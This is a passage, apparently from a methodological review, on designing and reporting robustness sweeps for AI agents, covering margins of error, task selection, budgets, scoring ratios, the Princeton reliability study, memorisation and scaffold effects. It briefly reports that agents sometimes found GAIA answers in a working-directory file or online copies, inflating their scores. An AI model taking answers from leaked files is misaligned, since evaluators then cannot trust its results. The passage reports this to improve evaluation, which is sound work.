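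In ShellBench, this correction roughly tripled the margin of error. The share of runs that broke a safety rule was 11.1 percentage points higher for Gemini 4 Carbon than for GPT-6 Astra. If each model's 4,500 runs were independent, the margin of error on this difference would be about 1.5 points. Koc and colleagues resampled whole tasks from the set of 100 and got an interval from 6.4 to 16.1 points, or about 5 points each way.

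### Which tasks to include

An agent that never solves a seed task can't do worse on its variants, so tasks that no agent solves bring the average drop closer to zero. Very easy tasks can do the same, as three of Honarvar and colleagues' exercises did. Leaving out both kinds makes a sweep more sensitive, but the result then applies only to tasks of medium difficulty.

Testers usually find suitable tasks by running the agent once and keeping those it passes. By definition, the agent's score on those tasks in that run is 100%. In ShellBench, about 14% of Astra's single successes would not repeat, so it would score about 86% on a second run of the same unchanged tasks. A tester who used the selection run as the clean score would report a 14-point drop even if the perturbation had no effect. For the average pairing of model and scaffold in ShellBench, the false drop would be about 25 points.

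The same problem affects any measure that takes the tasks an agent completed in clean form and counts how many it still completes when they are perturbed. Bernat and colleagues report such a measure for their robots. Any such figure needs to be compared with how many of the same tasks the agent completes on another clean run.

Honarvar and colleagues avoided most of this bias by choosing exercises that older models could reliably solve, then making new clean runs with the models under test, which passed 98.0% of them. However, the older models could solve only 2 of the 18 candidate exercises from Cybench, compared with 19 of the 20 from InterCode, so the selected exercises provide very little evidence about Cybench.

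A limited budget can also determine which tasks are reported. Of the 79 Toolathlon tasks defined for their sweep, Xu and colleagues reported on 25, because the rest did not complete both the clean run and all 12 variants within the compute budget. If the tasks ran in an arbitrary order until the budget ran out, leaving out the rest does little harm. If long tasks were less likely to finish, the sample leans towards short ones, which have fewer steps at which a defect can affect the run. And if some variants failed to finish because the perturbation made the agent repeat steps without making progress, the sweep excluded the tasks that were most affected. Drawing 25 tasks at random beforehand and finishing all of them would have used more compute if some were long, but would have avoided both possible biases.

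### What a full grid costs

The number of runs is the product of the numbers of tasks, versions, agents and repeats. For Honarvar and colleagues, that came to

16 × 24 × 13 × 5 = 24,960 runs

At 200,000 tokens per run, that could use up to about 5 billion tokens. Each extra version adds 1,040 runs, so the choice of versions largely determines token use. The next table compares their tree with other designs built from the same changes (renaming, four kinds of insertion and obfuscation).

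| Design | Versions per exercise | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The original, each change alone, and all four insertions together | 8 | 8,320 |
| The tree that Honarvar and colleagues used | 24 | 24,960 |
| Every combination of changes | 64 | 66,560 |
| Every combination, with the insertions in every possible order | 260 | 270,400 |

The smallest design would have shown that obfuscation does by far the most damage, using a third of the resources the tree needs, but not that insertions do more damage once the names in a program have changed. The larger designs would show which pairs and trios of insertions cause the trouble, but they take too many resources to justify unless someone needs that detail.

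Another compromise is to run only part of the grid. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which does not study agents, had three factors with four, three and three settings, the third being phrasing. A full grid would need 36 conditions, but the study ran 20. Twelve covered every combination of the first two factors with the standard phrasing, and eight tested the other two phrasings at only one setting of the second factor. This design can show whether a result holds when the phrasing changes, but not whether phrasing matters more at the settings left out.

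Prices vary so much that the same design can be cheap to run with one model and unaffordable with another. Koc and colleagues estimate that one ShellBench attempt costs $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol, before grading. At those prices, a sweep of 25 tasks with 12 variants each, run once, would cost about $360 with Astra and $60 with Sol. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, ran four of its twelve agents only once per task because of the cost, and warns that one run can't rank agents a few points apart.

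At the other extreme, Gupta's 480 main runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 12 cents in total. Running ten times as many tasks would have cost about $1.20, so most of the work is in writing the tasks and checking their variants.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A tester with a fixed number of runs can spend them on more tasks, more variants of each task or more repeats. For the average drop, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

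(1/n) × (T + V/v + S/(v × r) + S/c)

Here n is the number of tasks, v the number of variants per task, r the number of runs per variant and c the number of clean runs per task. T measures how much the true drop differs between tasks, V measures how much it differs between variants of one task, and S measures how much identical runs differ. More repeats reduce only the S terms. More variants also reduce the V term, and more tasks reduce every term.

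For runs that pass or fail, S equals the share of identical pairs in which a success is followed by a failure, which is 0.088 for Astra on ShellBench. The next table uses that value and assumes that the true drop has a standard deviation of 20 points both between tasks and between variants, so T and V are each 0.04. Every design has 600 runs.

| Tasks | Variants per task | Runs per variant | Clean runs per task | 95% margin for the average drop |
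|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 12 | 12 | ±12.1 points |
| 25 | 12 | 1 | 12 | ±9.4 points |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 3 | ±6.6 points |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ±5.7 points |

The first design uses most of its runs on repeats and is the least precise. The last three all need 300 valid variants, so checking the variants takes about the same work in each. The design with 300 tasks is the most precise, but many agent benchmarks have fewer tasks than that, and with one run of each version, it can't be used to tell whether a particular task got harder. A hundred tasks with three variants and three clean runs each is better for most purposes, because it is nearly as precise and the repeated clean runs show how much the agent's results vary between runs.

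Repeats help more when the tester cares only about the tasks in the set. A company that wants to know how an agent handles its own 40 routine jobs has no wider population to generalise to, so T drops out of the formula and run-to-run noise makes up a larger share of what remains. Even then, small effects take many runs to detect. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a power analysis based on ten runs of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point gain about 36.

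Estimates from a small trial can replace the assumed values. Five clean runs of 20 tasks give a rough estimate of S. Running a few variants of each task several times shows whether the drop varies more between tasks or between variants.

More comparisons also require a larger budget. If the three variants in the 100-task design are of different kinds and the tester wants to measure the drop for each separately, the margin grows from 6.6 to about 8.7 points. Making many comparisons also produces false positives. Ten models and 12 families of perturbation make 120 comparisons, of which about six would pass the usual 5% significance test even if no perturbation had any effect. *evalci* corrects for this over all the comparisons made, including any the tester might leave out of the report. Choosing one or two main comparisons before the sweep keeps that correction small and shows which parts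 of the grid need the most runs.

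## Reporting the results of a sweep

A sweep gives a clean score and a perturbed score for each group of tasks. The reported effect of the perturbation depends on how the tester combines the two scores, and common methods can produce different rankings of which groups are most fragile.

### Equal damage in three tiers

Suppose an agent passes 95% of easy tasks, 70% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones in clean runs, and one perturbation lowers the log-odds of success by 1 in every tier. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds (successes per failure), so lowering them by 1 divides the odds by about 2.72. In the medium tier, the odds fall from 2.33 to 0.86, which is a success rate of 0.86 / 1.86, or 46.2%.

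| Tier | Clean | Perturbed | Drop in points | Relative drop | Failures multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| Medium | 70% | 46.2% | 23.8 | 34.0% | 1.8 |
| Hard | 20% | 8.4% | 11.6 | 57.9% | 1.1 |

The perturbation lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount in every tier. But the medium tier loses the most percentage points, the hard tier loses the largest share of its successes, and the easy tier has the largest proportional increase in failures. A tester could therefore present any of the three as the most fragile by choosing which measure to report.

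A company needs the drop in percentage points to know how many more jobs in every hundred will fail, and the relative drop to know what share of the agent's current successes is at risk. A team that has planned for one failure in 20 easy jobs will care most that the failure rate is now one in eight.

A tester could report the change in log-odds instead. This change is the same in all three tiers only because the example assumes so. It also has no finite value when an agent passes all or none of its tasks, which happens often in small sets.

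The average relative drop also depends on whether it is calculated from the average scores or by averaging the separate relative drops. With equal numbers of tasks in each tier, average success falls from 61.7% to 47.4%, a relative drop of 23%, but the three tiers' relative drops average 33%. In real results, AgentPerturb's average drop of 26.4% on Toolathlon is calculated from the average scores, while the ten models' own relative drops average 29.9%.

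### Scores for several variants per task

Suppose each task has three variants of this strength, and all tasks in a tier have the same chance of success. The tester runs each seed task and each variant once. In the next table, C and P are the average clean and perturbed success rates, and y is 1 if the agent passes a variant and 0 if it fails.

| Score | Formula | Expected result | What the score leaves out |
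|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | C − P | 14.3 points | How far the score could have fallen |
| Relative drop | (C − P) / C | 23.2% | How few successes it rests on when C is low |
| Capped ratio | min(P / C, 1) | 0.77 | Any gain |
| Average over variants | Mean of y over all variants | 47.4% | Whether one variant causes most of the failures |
| Worst variant per task | Lowest y for each task, averaged over tasks | 25.6% | How much of the fall comes from having several variants |
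| Success after a clean pass | Mean of y on tasks whose clean run passed | 63.3% | Variants passed on tasks whose clean run failed |

The last two scores need a baseline from clean runs. The worst-variant score of 25.6% should be compared with the clean pass^3 of 40.3%, which is how often three clean runs of the same task would all pass, rather than with the clean score of 61.7%. Adding a fourth variant would lower the worst-variant score further, even if it was no harder than the others.

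The agent passes 63.3% of the variants of tasks it has just passed. It would pass only 77.4% of those tasks on a second clean run, so the perturbation accounts for about 14 points of the 37-point drop from 100%.

### Princeton's three robustness ratios

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the capped ratio for three kinds of robustness. If Acc₀ is the agent's clean accuracy, then

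R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

R_env = min(Acc_env / Acc₀, 1)

R_prompt = min(Acc_prompt / Acc₀, 1)

The other accuracies come from runs with failing tools, a reformatted environment and reworded requests. The overall robustness score is the average of the three ratios.

The researchers, all at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 because an earlier review had found errors in them. Each model ran every clean task five times, using one scaffold per benchmark.

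For prompt robustness, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, the simulated customer also used this style in later messages. The protocol describes a filter for very short rewordings but no check that the meaning survived, and two of its own examples change the task. In a GAIA-style question, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording names France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps. In another example, from a stronger setting that the main results don't use, a passenger's "3 checked bags" become three bags that he will have with him.

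To measure environment robustness, the software changed names and formats. In τ-bench, it renamed "flight_number" to "flightNumber", changed 14:00 to 2:00 PM, and wrapped each response in an extra layer of structure. It translated renamed parameters back before running a tool, so a correct call still worked. In GAIA, many of the changes were to the question itself, such as lower-case text, a different date format or an added "please" and "thank you". The GAIA environment score is therefore partly another measure of robustness to wording.

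For fault robustness, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures made up 90% of the faults, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty responses. However, in the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens on

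0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one error, compared with 89% if every fault reached it.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures gracefully but remain vulnerable to rewording. If the experiment ran as the pseudocode describes, much of this contrast may come from the retries, which would have kept most faults from reaching the agent, while it had to handle every reworded request.

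### Current values

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, listed these ratios for the 15 agents on 25 November 2026. The averages and counts were calculated from the dashboard's rounded scores.

| Type of robustness | Lowest | Average | Highest | Agents at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Prompt | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0 |

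Rewording tasks lowered scores more on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most leading models lost little. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to a narrow set of valid tool calls, whereas a slight misreading on GAIA can send an agent on a different web search. In older versions of Princeton's dashboard, *Robustness on GAIA* (15 June 2026) listed prompt ratios from 0.60 to 0.94 for 12 agents. *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* (29 April), which still included the faulty tasks, listed ratios from 0.77 to 1.00 for 13 agents.

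In the older GAIA figures, weaker agents were more sensitive to rewording than stronger ones, and the difference looks much larger as a ratio than in percentage points. The six agents with an accuracy above 35% had prompt ratios of 0.87 or more, and the other six had ratios of 0.84 or less. If the listed accuracy is the clean score behind each ratio, the stronger group lost an average of 10% of its successes, or about 5.5 points, and the weaker group lost 28%, or about 8.0 points.

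These ratios may also have been too high. Before the final version of the study, agents could sometimes find GAIA's answers in a file in their working directory or in copies online. An agent that finds the answers can pass however the request is worded, which pushes its ratio towards 1. Princeton has since blocked access to both.

### How the cap distorts the ratio

Capping the ratio of perturbed to clean successes at 1 removes chance gains but keeps chance losses. Suppose an agent passes 20 of 26 tasks in clean runs, and a perturbation has no effect on it. By chance, it passes 18 tasks in one perturbed sweep and 22 in another. The uncapped ratios are 0.90 and 1.10, which average 1.00. The capped ratios are 0.90 and 1.00, which average 0.95, so the agent seems to have lost 5% of its successes.

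If the uncapped ratio is normally distributed around 1 with standard deviation s, the capped ratio averages about 1 − 0.4s. With a standard deviation of 0.08, a harmless perturbation would produce an average capped ratio of 0.97, the same as the dashboard's average for faults. The dashboard's average could therefore reflect a small real loss or none.

The bias is larger for agents whose results vary more between runs, and for benchmarks with fewer tasks. An inconsistent agent can therefore get a lower robustness score than a consistent one even if the perturbation affects neither, which undermines the purpose of measuring consistency and robustness separately. With the cap, readers also can't tell whether the eight agents with a fault ratio of 1.00 stayed the same or improved. An improvement might have exposed a problem in the setup, such as a rewording that gives away part of the answer.

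A tester can avoid all this by publishing P / C without a cap, along with its confidence interval. A ratio of 1.04 with an interval from 0.95 to 1.13 is easy to understand.

Another limit on the scale hid an error in the same study. Its outcome-consistency score measures how often repeated runs of a task agree. The correct formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that pass, so a task passed in four of five runs should score 0.36. An earlier version overestimated the variation and gave every task with mixed results a negative score. The software replaced these scores with 0, which looked valid because it is the correct score for an even split. Four outside readers reported the error.

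### Reliability and accuracy over time

The main finding of Rabanser and colleagues is that 24 months of model releases brought steady gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They added newer models for the final version and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

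One overall reliability score averages robustness, consistency and predictability. Consistency covers outcomes, actions and costs across repeated runs, and predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety has a separate score because an average could conceal rare but severe harm.

The finding is weak evidence about robustness in particular. Robustness on GAIA was one of the exceptions that improved noticeably over time, and elsewhere the scores had little room to rise. On the November dashboard, all 15 agents scored between 0.84 and 0.99 for robustness, while predictability ranged from 0.43 to 0.84. An agent with 27.9% accuracy scored 0.95 for robustness, and one with 74.6% accuracy scored 0.94. A flat trend in robustness may therefore mean that the perturbations were too easy to separate old models from new ones.

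### Why other studies find larger drops

The Princeton ratios are mostly close to 1, while AgentPerturb's average scores fell by about a fifth on one benchmark and a quarter on the other, and some studies report much larger drops. Most of this difference comes from what the perturbations remove. Rabanser and colleagues chose changes that should leave the agent with everything it needs. Expressing earlier results as ratios of perturbed to clean success makes the pattern easier to see.

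| Benchmark | Perturbation | Does the agent still have the information it needs? | P / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRobustBench | Renamed tools | Yes | 0.95 |
| AgentRobustBench (o4-mini) | Typos and paraphrases | Yes | 0.93 |
| ToolRobustBench | Evidence deleted from tool outputs | Often not | 0.15 |
| AM-Bench | Goal deleted, with nobody to ask | No | 0.16 |
| Evolve-CTF | Four kinds of harmless code inserted | Yes | 0.65 |
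| StressWeb | Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | Yes | 0.58 |

The two ToolRobustBench rows are the best evidence because they have the same models and seed tasks. AgentPerturb mixes changes that preserve the needed information with changes that remove it, so, as expected, its average falls in between.

The last two rows are exceptions. Their ratios fell to around 0.6 even though no information was missing, because agents also fail when a change adds a lot of work or breaks a habit. Grouping perturbations by whether they preserve the needed information will explain most of the difference between high and low ratios, but a report should also state how much extra work a correct solution takes.

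### Separating competence from robustness

An agent can fail a variant because of the perturbation or because it could not do the original task. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these causes by checking whether an agent that succeeds on a plain request also succeeds when the same requirements emerge from a longer conversation.

They built five coding tasks from real changes to open-source projects. One asks for code that raises an error if a required secret is missing, but returns a default value if an optional one is. The direct request states these rules once. Four alternative histories lead to the same rules by different routes:

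- Duplicate repeats the requirements.
- Split spreads them over several messages.
- Override asks for an old behaviour first and then replaces it.
- Cancellation adds a temporary requirement and then withdraws it.

Two reviewers, working independently, each recovered the intended final requirements from all 25 histories. The agent sees the whole history before it starts work, so it never has to work around code written for an abandoned requirement. Wu and colleagues also included a paraphrase of the direct request and a version with neutral filler. Seven models in two scaffolds attempted all seven versions three times, which gives 5 × 7 × 2 × 7 × 3 = 1,470 runs.

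On average, agents succeeded in 78.8% of runs with the direct request and 78.7% of runs with one of the four alternatives. Wu and colleagues then compared runs in blocks, each containing one run of the direct request and one of each alternative, all with the same task, model, scaffold and repeat number. Of the 127 blocks with usable results for all five runs, 100 had a successful direct run. In 35 of those 100, the agent failed at least one alternative. With the five tasks weighted equally, this failure rate was 36.4%, with a 95% interval from 25.6% to 45.1%.

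Equal averages can thus hide changes in which runs succeed. But some runs would change between success and failure even if the request stayed the same. The 100 direct successes were matched with 400 runs of the alternatives, of which 51 (about 13%) failed. Similarly, about 14% of GPT-6 Astra's single successes in ShellBench would not repeat on an identical task. If each of four identical reruns had a 10% chance of failing, 34% of blocks would contain at least one failure.

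The differences between histories also fit this explanation. Duplicate, which only repeats the requirements, had the most failures after a direct success (19), and override had the fewest (8). Wu and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs vary at random, and they don't attribute the failures to revised requirements as such. Their two extra versions measure the effect of wording and length on average success, not how often a direct success would repeat. The three repeats of each direct request could provide that rate, but the paper doesn't report it.

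With that baseline added, the method would suit any sweep. The success rate on the direct request measures competence, and the result after a direct success measures robustness. The number of eligible blocks belongs beside the robustness figure because it depends on competence. *SpecPath* had 25 direct successes on one task and only 10 on another.

Wu and colleagues also account for missing runs in unusual detail. They scored 1,194 of the 1,470 runs and excluded 276, of which 93 failed at the model provider, 170 had invalid records and 13 had problems in the grading software. Because one missing run makes a block incomplete, these exclusions left only 127 of 210 possible blocks complete. Wu and colleagues counted runs that reached the time limit as failures. When they repeated 41 of these runs with twice the time, 26 of the 32 they could score succeeded, so the results depend partly on the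 time limit.

### Whether the grader's score tracks known damage

Most of the scores above assume a run either passes or fails. When a grader gives partial credit, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is hard to interpret unless the tester knows how the grader scores work of known quality.

Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorkflowPerturb* on written plans rather than agent runs. They used language models to remove, merge or reword a set share of the steps in 4,973 workflows, which are lists of steps with a required order. They then compared each of the 44,757 altered versions with the original using seven automatic scores, five of which are shown in the table. The last column is for harmless rewording, for which a good grader should give a score near 1.

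| Automatic score | 10% of steps removed | 30% removed | 50% removed | 50% reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching steps and connections (Graph F1) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Order of steps (Kendall's τ) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Language-model judge (GPT-4o) | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

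The judge's score rightly doesn't change when a plan is reworded and falls when steps are missing, but it is nearly the same whether 30% or half of the steps are gone. A tester who saw an agent's judged score fall from 0.64 to 0.36 would know that something was missing but not how much. BLEU gives about 0.5 both to a plan missing 30% of its steps and to a complete plan that has been reworded. BERTScore rises as the share of missing steps goes from 30% to 50%. As used here, it compares only as many steps as the shorter plan contains, and the few that remain tend to match better.

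The percentages also understate how much was removed. Half the workflows have only five or six steps, and the smallest edit removes a whole step, so "10% removed" usually means 17% or 20%. As with perturbation strength, a report should give the actual change as well as the label.

A metric can look reliable on average and still be unreliable for individual cases. Kanda and colleagues suggest treating a Graph F1 below 0.75 as a warning. This threshold flags nearly every plan that has lost half its steps, but it fails to flag 41.6% of those that have lost 30%. It also flags about a fifth of the plans in which half the steps were only reworded.

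Testers can run the same check on agent tasks that end in a written report. They can take a few reports that deserve full marks, delete known numbers of required findings from copies, and give both versions to the grader. The scores show roughly how much missing work a given drop in score represents.

### A results table and the facts to state with it

The next table shows how to report the main results of a sweep, using invented numbers. They describe 100 calendar tasks, half of them simple bookings and half bookings with a conflict. The agent ran each seed task three times and one variant of each type once.

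| Condition | Success | Simple, conflict | Drop in points (95% interval) | Relative drop | Success after a clean pass | Unscored runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 92%, 68% | – | – | 89% | 3 of 300 |
| Request reworded | 71% | 87%, 55% | 9 (0 to 18) | 11% | 81% | 1 of 100 |
| First booking call times out | 60% | 78%, 42% | 20 (11 to 29) | 25% | 70% | 6 of 100 |

The 89% in the clean row is the chance that a second clean run passes after the first has passed, so rewording lowers success by 8 points from that baseline, not by 19 from 100%. The success rates count unscored runs as failures. Excluding those runs would raise the success rate for timeouts from 60% to 64%, which readers can calculate only because the table gives the number of unscored runs. Variants in which the agent should ask or stop need a separate table that pairs each with its feasible version.

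Alongside the table, a report should state:

- **Agent:** the exact model, provider, scaffold and settings, the limits on tokens and time, and the dates of the runs.
- **Seed tasks:** how many there were, how the tester chose them, and how many dropped out at each stage.
- **Perturbations:** the target and exact edit for each type, with an example, and whether the agent still has the information it needs.
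- **Validity:** how the tester checked the variants, how many failed the check, and how many faulty ones probably remain.
- **Repeats:** the number of runs per seed task and per variant, and how often identical clean runs disagreed.
- **Scoring:** the formula for each score, including any cap and the order of averaging, and how the grader handled work that was known to be right or wrong.
- **Raw results:** the outcome of every run, labelled by task and variant, so that readers can calculate a different score if they need one.

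## What a drop in score does and does not show

Suppose rewording the requests lowers the calendar agent's success rate from 80% to 71%, and the tester has valid variants and enough clean runs to rule out chance. At least four problems could cause this drop. The agent may depend on a surface detail, such as a time in the form "09:00". It may have memorised the published tasks during training and fail to recognise them when they are reworded. The reworded requests may take more work for any solver. The scaffold may also be at fault, for example by cutting off long requests before the model reads them.

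Each problem needs a different repair, and each should leave different signs.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on surface detail | Success falls even when the variant takes no extra work, and on unpublished tasks too | Give the variants to an agent that never trained on the original form |
| Memory of the published task | The drop is larger on published tasks than on new ones of the same kind | Make the same change to newly written tasks, or test directly what the model remembers |
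| Added difficulty | People slow down too, successful runs cost more, and a larger budget recovers some of the loss | Raise the limits, or do the extra work for the agent |
| Weakness of the scaffold | The drop changes when the same model runs in another scaffold | Run the same variants in a second scaffold |

More than one explanation can apply to the same agent.

### Renamed commands in a household simulator

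In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) changed the commands, such as "go to" and "take", that an agent types in Alfworld, a text simulation of household chores. They updated the simulator, the task instructions and the worked examples to match, so an agent that read its instructions had everything it needed.

They tried this on three agents with the same 8-billion-parameter base model. The training data for AgentGym and Agent-FLAN included Alfworld, while AgentRefine's did not. The table shows success rates on 134 tasks.

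| Change to the commands | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 67.2% | 44.8% |
| "With" becomes "using" when cleaning, heating or cooling | 29.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| "Go to" becomes "move to" | 49.2% | 51.4% | 51.5% |
| "Take X from Y" becomes "from Y take X" | 32.8% | 27.6% | 54.5% |
| No space between an object's name and its number | 38.8% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

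Xia and colleagues report that AgentGym lost 25.6 points and Agent-FLAN lost 30.3. These losses come from averages that include the unchanged tasks and a fifth condition, in which they kept the commands but retrained the agents without any Alfworld data. Over the four renamings alone, AgentGym lost 24.4 points and Agent-FLAN lost 29.0, so the conclusion hardly changes.

AgentRefine did slightly better with the new commands than with the old ones, so the new commands are not harder in themselves. The other two agents had apparently learned to produce particular strings of words. Xia and colleagues suggest that these agents memorised which actions go with which observations. The experiment can't show whether they also remembered particular test tasks, because all Alfworld tasks share the same commands.

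Retraining the agents without Alfworld data also shows how much the familiar wording mattered. AgentGym then solved 5.9% of the tasks and Agent-FLAN 1.5%. When the commands changed, both agents trained with the data kept a little over half of their gain over those scores.

These are small models from before mid-2025, and some newer models' scores drop much less. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026), three models looked for the fault in a program, with and without code changes that preserved its behaviour. Luna 6's score fell from 98.2% to 96.7% and Qwen 3.8's from 98.8% to 97.9%, while Sol 6.1 scored 99.9% on both versions. However, these tasks were so easy that a large drop was unlikely. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested a harder task, analysing code for security weaknesses. It reports average relative drops of 31.8% to 38.0%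 for three families of code changes, across six pairings of model and scaffold.

### Robots that reach for missing objects

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines LIBERO, a benchmark for robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. LIBERO's test tasks repeat its training tasks, with only slight shifts in where the objects start, and the policies succeeded on more than 90% of them. When the researchers moved objects further or changed the task, success rates collapsed, in many cases to zero. On one set of tasks with moved objects, the policy pi0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and pi0 never did.

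A policy that perceived objects poorly could have failed in the same way. Better evidence of memorization comes from tests in which the robot should have behaved differently. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stands. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movements as before. These are demonstrations on individual scenes, without counts of how often the behavior occurred, but a policy that was locating the bottle or following the instruction would not have acted this way.

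The nonsense instruction also shows that a small drop can mislead, because a policy that ignores its instruction will pass any test of rewording. A tester can check for this in the calendar task by sending an empty request. If the agent books the "Review" meeting anyway, its success on reworded requests does not measure how well it reads them.

Like the Alfworld results, these findings describe particular models, here three policies available in 2025. Memorising was also unusually rewarding because the training and test tasks were nearly identical.

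### Why a drop does not prove memorisation

Current models may well remember benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that benchmark "increasingly contaminated" because frontier models had seen some of its problems in training. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened several SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of its headline results.

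Surface habits, extra work and scaffold faults all produce drops on perturbed versions of tasks the model has never seen, so a large drop does not prove that the model had memorised the task.

A model can also pass a perturbed task through memorisation. Suppose a tester rewrites the code of a software project but leaves the bug report unchanged. If the model was trained on the original report and fix, the report may be enough for it to produce the right change and pass. A badly contaminated benchmark could therefore show almost no drop in score.

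Comparing published tasks with new ones helps estimate how much of a drop in score comes from memorization. Suppose rewording lowers the calendar agent's score by 12 points on published tasks and by 10 on similar tasks written after the model's training ended. If the two sets are equally hard and otherwise equally sensitive to rewording, memorization explains only about 2 of the 12 points. Measuring a difference that small may require several hundred tasks.

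A tester can also check more directly whether a model remembers a task. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts split each SWE-bench Verified problem into pieces, from broad to specific, and revealed them to a model over several rounds. The model started with the task's identifier and a few pieces, and it could not see the project's code, the reference fix or the tests. After each round, the experts checked whether its answer contained task-specific details they had not yet shown it. A model might guess some details from general knowledge of a well-known project, but an exact, unusual detail is hard to explain without memory of the task.

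*SWE Atlas* compared agents' patches with the reference patch and found much less overlap than word-for-word recall would produce. That rules out simple copying, but a model could still have memorized which file to edit and roughly what to change, then written the code itself.

An agent with internet access can look up the published fix during the run instead of remembering it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a locked test setup that prevents this, but acknowledges that the setup does not address fixes the model saw in training. If a perturbation makes the fix harder to find online, the resulting drop in score could be mistaken for a sign of memorisation.

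### When the variant takes more work

The obfuscated programs in Evolve-CTF, on which agents' success fell from 98.0% to 28.4%, are the clearest case of added difficulty. Obfuscation leaves the program's behavior and the hidden string that solves the exercise unchanged, but people use it to slow down anyone who reads the code. A human expert with a fixed amount of time would also solve fewer of these exercises.

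An agent is fragile if it can do everything the variant requires but fails because of an irrelevant change. Scrambling a program is a relevant change because it adds decoding work that the original exercise didn't require. An agent that fails may lack the skill to decode the program, or may run out of tokens before it finishes. Nearly all the failures in Evolve-CTF came at the token limit, but this doesn't show which of these was the cause, since an agent that would never have succeeded also uses up its tokens.

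A tester could separate these possibilities in three steps:

1. Raise the token limit. If the agent now succeeds, it had the skill but not the budget.
2. If it still fails, add a readable copy of the program beside the obfuscated one. Success at this point means that decoding was the obstacle.
3. If it fails even with the readable copy, the odd-looking code is probably distracting it, which is fragility in the ordinary sense.

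Less drastic changes are harder to classify. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, renaming variables and adding dead code (code that never runs) lowered accuracy by at most 1 point. Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 lost 2.1 to 3.8 points when the changes rewrote loops or negated conditions twice. This fits the idea that models cope with surface changes but lose accuracy when they have more to work out. However, in about 70% of the new errors, the model blamed one of the doubly negated conditions. A condition that begins "not not" is harmless but looks like a mistake, so its appearance may have misled the models more than the extra logic did. Testing a rewrite that takes as much thought but looks ordinary would help separate the two effects.

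Some changes should make the work easier, such as removing dead code, which leaves less to read. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* includes this transformation in the family with the largest average drop, 38.0%. If removing dead code on its own also lowers success, the amount of code to read is unlikely to be the reason. But the transformation edits a median of 157 lines across eight files, so the agent may have lost cues it relied on, or no longer recognised code it had seen in training.

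### The same model in two scaffolds

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, tested whether the effect of a perturbation depends on the scaffold. They took 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, left the bug reports alone and rewrote the projects' code in ways that keep its behaviour. Their 14 transformations fall into two groups:

- **Rewrites of existing code.** Examples are swapping the two branches of a condition, spelling out a loop step by step, renaming local variables and splitting a piece of text in two.
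- **Additions that do nothing.** These include unreachable blocks and conditions that are always true. They also include decoys, which are unused strings or methods that contain a keyword from the report and so turn up when the agent searches for it.

A program generated each variant at random. It chose three of the 14 transformations and a set of files to change, always including the files that the reference fix edits, and rewrote 70% of the suitable places in each file. In a typical task, the changes targeted about 7% of the lines. To check the transformations, Mahmud and colleagues applied each one throughout three projects and ran nearly 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same results as before.

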